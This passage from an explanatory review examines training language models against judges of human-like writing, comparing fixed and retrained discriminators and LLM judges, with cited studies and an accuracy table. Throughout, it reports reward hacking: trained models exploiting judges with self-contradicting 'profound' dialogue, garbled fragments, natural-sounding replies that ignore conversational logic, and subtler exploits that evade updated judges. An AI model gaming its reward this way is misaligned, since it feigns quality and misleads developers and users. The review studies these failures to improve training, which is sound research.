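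Training against a fixed judge can overshoot, as the phrase in the earlier table shows. Suppose the model starts with a rate of 25 per cent and the judge's scores stay at 0.17 with the phrase and 0.56 without it. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula for the optimum in the section on post-training gives a final rate of about 0.7 per cent, far below the human 5 per cent, because the judge keeps rewarding the phrase's absence after the model has stopped overusing it.

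Retraining the judge reverses the reward, because the model's rate has fallen to 0.7 per cent and the phrase is now a strong sign of a human author. If the model adapted fully to the new judge, its rate would jump to about 95 per cent. Alternating between small updates to the model and the judge can avoid such swings. The rate would then settle at about 8 per cent, slightly above the human rate because the penalty still pulls the model towards its starting point.

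*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) also reports that a constantly changing reward destabilises training. Damani and colleagues retrained their judge only when its accuracy on the latest texts fell below 80 per cent, and kept texts from earlier in training among its examples so that it would still detect old faults. These measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

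Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a fixed judge with one that was retrained. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5's answers, using a judge that tried to tell the imitations from the originals. With the fixed judge, the imitations deteriorated after about 300 training steps, and some answers grew to 1,300 tokens. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the judge was retrained. These models were imitating another model's writing, but a fixed judge of human writing would have the same weakness.

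Stable training does not guarantee variety. Ye and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the imitator was too simple to reproduce the whole target distribution. Ordinary training spread the imitator's output over the full range, while adversarial training concentrated it on the part the imitator could match. Adversarial training might similarly lead a language model that can't reproduce the full range of human writing to produce only a few convincing kinds of text.

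A developer can also update a judge by adding written rules. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the penalties that one such system added while a model learned to write stories. The system added one at step 10 for dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself, one at step 15 for garbled fragments of text, and, as late as step 85, one for stories whose entire world was a transparent allegory for one emotional lesson. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that such a process may end with the model using a subtler exploit that the updated judge does not recognise.

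### Language models as judges

Instead of training a discriminator, a developer can ask an existing language model which text seems human. This judge does not learn from the output of the model being trained, so it has no direct information about how often that model repeats itself. It can only apply what it has already learned about machine writing.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot companion against a judge of human-likeness. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became stranger. The team collected replies that the judge had scored too highly and used them, along with an ordinary test set, to compare several judges.

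| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on misleading replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that saw only the reply did best on both tests but failed in training, where the chatbot learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. The judge that also saw the conversation did much worse on the misleading replies, but it was the only one the team found usable for training. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts therefore does not show how well it will hold up when a model is trained against it.

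The chatbot scored 2.85 on a public test of human-likeness before fine-tuning, 3.08 after fine-tuning on conversations, and 3.12 after training against the judge. Most of the improvement on that test came from the fine-tuning.

The strongest models are now much better at recognising machine prose, but a model that recognises it may still prefer it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had language models compare sections of academic papers written by experts with versions written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. The judges preferred the machine version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases. Adjusting the scoring criteria to favour the expert writing in a training set reversed this preference on new papers. The question a judge is given and the examples used to set its criteria can therefore matter as much as its ability.

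Training that changes how a model writes does not necessarily change its preferences as a judge to match. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of models through post-training and had each model write stories and judge those of the other family. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed how much they preferred predictable stories as judges. It did damage their judgement of creativity. When asked which text was more creative, one judge chose a version of a story with its word order scrambled over the original 87 per cent of the time.

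Learning from people's preferences does not guarantee variety either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges trained on labels from a model that had learned from votes on human-written Reddit stories. Models trained against these judges still converged in style.

### Whether a better judge would be enough

The theory of adversarial training suggests that a good enough judge would solve the problem. The judge could learn any consistent difference between human and machine writing, including differences no researcher has thought to list, and the model could then correct it. Methods without a trained judge lack this advantage. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, train a model to match statistics of whole texts, but they choose the features in advance. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards groups of stories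 that differ in genre, style, tone and names, which encourages variety but doesn't ensure that it resembles human variety.

The opposing view is that the model will learn to raise the judge's score instead of writing more like a human. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, if a model could behave in any way at all, raising an imperfect score could lower the real objective in all but trivial cases. That result applies to a fixed score. Retraining the judge can partly address the problem by removing the reward for an exploit once it becomes common. But the judge has to detect the exploit first, and a judge that reads only summaries, or one reply at a time, will miss differences that appear only in full texts or across many texts.

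Even a perfect judge of human-likeness would not measure quality, since people write bad stories too. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the discriminator's score alone, its stories stayed close to human ones in their features but won only slightly more comparisons. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 machine-written texts that experts had edited, which rewards good writing more directly. But a text improved by an expert can still contain much of the model's style.

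The evidence favours retrained judges over fixed ones and suggests that they can make a model's stories more varied and more human in theme and tone. There is much weaker evidence that they can remove every difference in wording from a long text. The judge used in training is not a reliable test of this, because optimising against a known detector lowers its scores whether or not the writing has become more human. A fairer test would be to train a new classifier to distinguish the finished model's full texts from human ones and see whether it did better than guessing.
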